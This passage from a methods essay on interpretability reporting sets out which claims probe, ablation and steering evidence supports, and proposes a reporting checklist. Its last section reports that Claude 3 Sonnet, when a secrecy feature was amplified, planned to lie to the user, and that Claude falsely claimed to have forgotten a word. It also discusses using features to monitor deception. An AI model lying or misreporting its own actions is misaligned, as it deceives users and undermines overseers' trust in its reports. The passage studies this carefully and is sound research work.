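The table below matches common results with sentences they support. Y is the property a researcher is interested in, and Z is a rival property that usually accompanies Y. The last column shows which rows follow Joshi and colleagues' examples and which are inferences from the limits of each method.

| Evidence | Sentence it permits | Sentence that goes too far | Basis |
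|---|---|---|---|
| A probe beats suitable baselines | "Y is decodable from this layer by a linear probe on these inputs" | "This layer represents Y" | Joshi and colleagues |
| A word gets a high attribution score | "This word contributed this much to the output, relative to this baseline" | "The model has a state for Y" | Inference |
| A label predicts when a learned feature is active | "This feature is active mainly on text about Y" | "This feature plays a role in how the model handles Y" | Joshi and colleagues |
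| Patching or steering changes the output | "Changing this state changes the output in the conditions we tested" | "This is the mechanism for Y" | Joshi and colleagues |
| Removing information about Y does far more harm than a random removal of the same size | "On this task, the model relies on information about Y at this layer" | "The model keeps Y only here" | Inference |
| The state follows Y on inputs where Y and Z differ | "The state tracks Y more closely than Z" | "The state means Y" | Inference |
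| Correcting the state repairs the model's own errors | "For this task, the state represents Y by Harding's criteria" | "The state represents Y on any theory of content" | Inference |
| Several consumers use the state in the different ways its content predicts | "On this theory of content, the state represents Y" | "The model believes that Y" | Inference |

The rows do not build on one another. A researcher could show that a state tracks the subject's number more closely than the nearest noun's without showing that the model uses that state, or the reverse. A paper with both results may use both sentences, but neither result can substitute for the other.

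### What a full report states

In biology, the MIAME standard lists the minimum that researchers must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. Lan and colleagues cite it as a precedent for interpretability, where Barez and colleagues still find no established reporting practices. A comparable minimum for representation claims might have eight entries.

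- The vehicle: the layer, the position in the text, and the direction, neuron or learned feature. For a learned feature, the report should also identify the autoencoder.
- The property, and the rivals that the data separate it from. Joshi and colleagues point out that a label depends on the examples used for contrast. A feature might seem to concern honesty if the honest examples are also the formal ones.
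- The inputs: which sentences or prompts, how the researcher chose them, and which kinds are missing.
- The method, with its baselines and controls.
- The consumer: which later part of the model uses the state, or a plain admission that nobody has looked.
- The effect: what changed in the output, by how much, and how much a control intervention changed it.
- The error cases: what the state was like when the model went wrong, and whether correcting it helped.
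- The theory of content assumed, if the report says "represents" in more than the engineering sense.

Joshi and colleagues' checklist covers the property, its rivals, the inputs, the method and the effect in some form. The other entries are inferences. The one about the consumer is drawn from Ramsey's challenge, and the one about errors is drawn from Harding's third criterion. Landau and Keren come close to both when they say that a robust account of representation must identify the vehicles that carry content and explain how they contribute to success and failure.

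Few papers could fill in every entry, but a blank entry is still useful because it shows the next researcher what to test. When two reports list their vehicles and inputs, a reader can at least see whether they disagree or describe different things, which a general statement of limitations would not show. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of one mechanism. A third study later found that both explanations were partly right, but that the studies' methods had made them impossible to compare.

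### Rewriting "This layer represents grammatical number"

The sentence from the imaginary study can now say more as the evidence grows. The numbers are invented, and the wordings are suggestions that follow the table. With nothing but the probe, the researcher could write:

> A linear probe recovered whether the subject was singular or plural from layer 8's activations in 950 of 1,000 new English sentences. The probe may have been detecting the number of the noun nearest the verb, which we did not test separately.

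Suppose the researcher then collects 200 sentences, such as "The keys to the cabinet", in which the two nouns differ in number.

> The probe's output matched the subject in 184 of these sentences and the nearest noun in 16. Layer 8 therefore tracks the subject more closely than the nearest noun. The subject was also the first noun in every sentence, so the layer may be tracking the first noun.

Neither passage mentions what the model does with the information. An ablation lets the researcher add:

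> The model chose the right verb in 900 of 1,000 sentences. After we removed the directions that carry information about grammatical number at layer 8, it was right in 520, close to chance. After we removed equally many random directions instead, it was right in 890. On these sentences, the choice between "is" and "are" relies on information about grammatical number at layer 8.

In an abstract, this evidence would support the sentence "Layer 8 carries information about grammatical number that the model uses to choose verbs." This wording is hardly longer than the original. It doesn't depend on a theory of content and would be true even if the layer were only a causal relay.

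The word "represents" becomes reasonable once the researcher has studied the model's mistakes.

> In 40 of the model's 100 errors, the probe read the wrong number for the subject. We changed the activation until the probe read the right one, while keeping a second probe's reading of the nearest noun the same. This corrected 30 of the 40 verbs, whereas scrambling the information would have corrected about 20. By Harding's criteria, layer 8 represents the subject's number for this task and misrepresented it in these 30 sentences.

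Naming the criteria matters here because an automatic tap can also meet them. A reader who thinks the criteria are too weak can accept every figure in the passage and still reject its last sentence. To answer that reader, the researcher would need to find further consumers, and could then appeal to a theory.

The same state also guides the choice between "it" and "they" in the next sentence and the answer to "How many were there?" On Shea's theory, which bases content on what explains a system's success, the state represents the subject's number. On a theory like Neander's, which bases content on what the state responds to, it may represent only the first noun's number.

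The concession in the last sentence is useful because it shows which experiment to run next. That experiment needs sentences in which another noun comes before the subject, such as "Near the cabinet the keys".

### Rewriting a claim about deception

In the abstract of their paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues report features "representing deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, and bias" and add that these "causally influence model outputs when manipulated". A steering experiment can support the second phrase but nothing stronger, and the audit's codebook ranks the first phrase one level higher.

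One feature behind the claim, number 268,551 in the smallest of the three autoencoders, is labeled "secrecy or discreetness". The paper gives two sorts of evidence for this label. The passages that activate the feature most strongly are about secret or discreet conduct. And when the researchers held the feature at five times its highest observed value, Claude used its reasoning scratchpad to plan to lie to the user and keep a secret.

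The feature's examples show that secrecy is different from deception. In one of the strongest passages, a hypothetical donor gives to a synagogue under a pseudonym, which conceals the donor's identity but need not mislead anyone about anything that matters. Another passage mentions that secret laws can compel companies. A monitor that treated this feature as a sign of deception might raise an alarm whenever a user asked about anonymous donations.

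The steering result does not settle the matter either. A feature for secrecy, pushed far beyond its normal range, could well lead to a lie, since lying is one way to keep a secret. A more exact version of the claim would be:

> One learned feature responds most strongly to text about secrecy and discretion, including text that involves no deception. When we held it at five times its highest observed value, Claude 3 Sonnet planned to lie to the user. These results do not show whether the feature is active when the model deceives someone without steering, or whether the model relies on it at ordinary strengths.

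This rewording is an inference from the paper's evidence, and Templeton and colleagues would probably not object to its substance. They say their work does not show that any of the features are useful for safety. But that caution is in the body of the paper, while the phrase "representing deception" is in the abstract.

They also describe a case closer to what a safety team would want. They asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and Claude claimed it had. Just before the false answer, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active without any steering. When they raised that feature to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't really forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. They could therefore write that "a feature for internal conflict was active before one false answer, and strengthening it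 made the answer true". This evidence doesn't justify calling it a deception feature, because it may be active in any dilemma, including one the model resolves honestly.

To justify saying that a feature "represents deception", researchers would need to show that it is active when the model deceives without being steered, and inactive when the model keeps a harmless secret, writes a liar's lines in a play or makes an honest mistake. Reducing the feature's activation should also reduce deception without making the model less willing to keep a secret.
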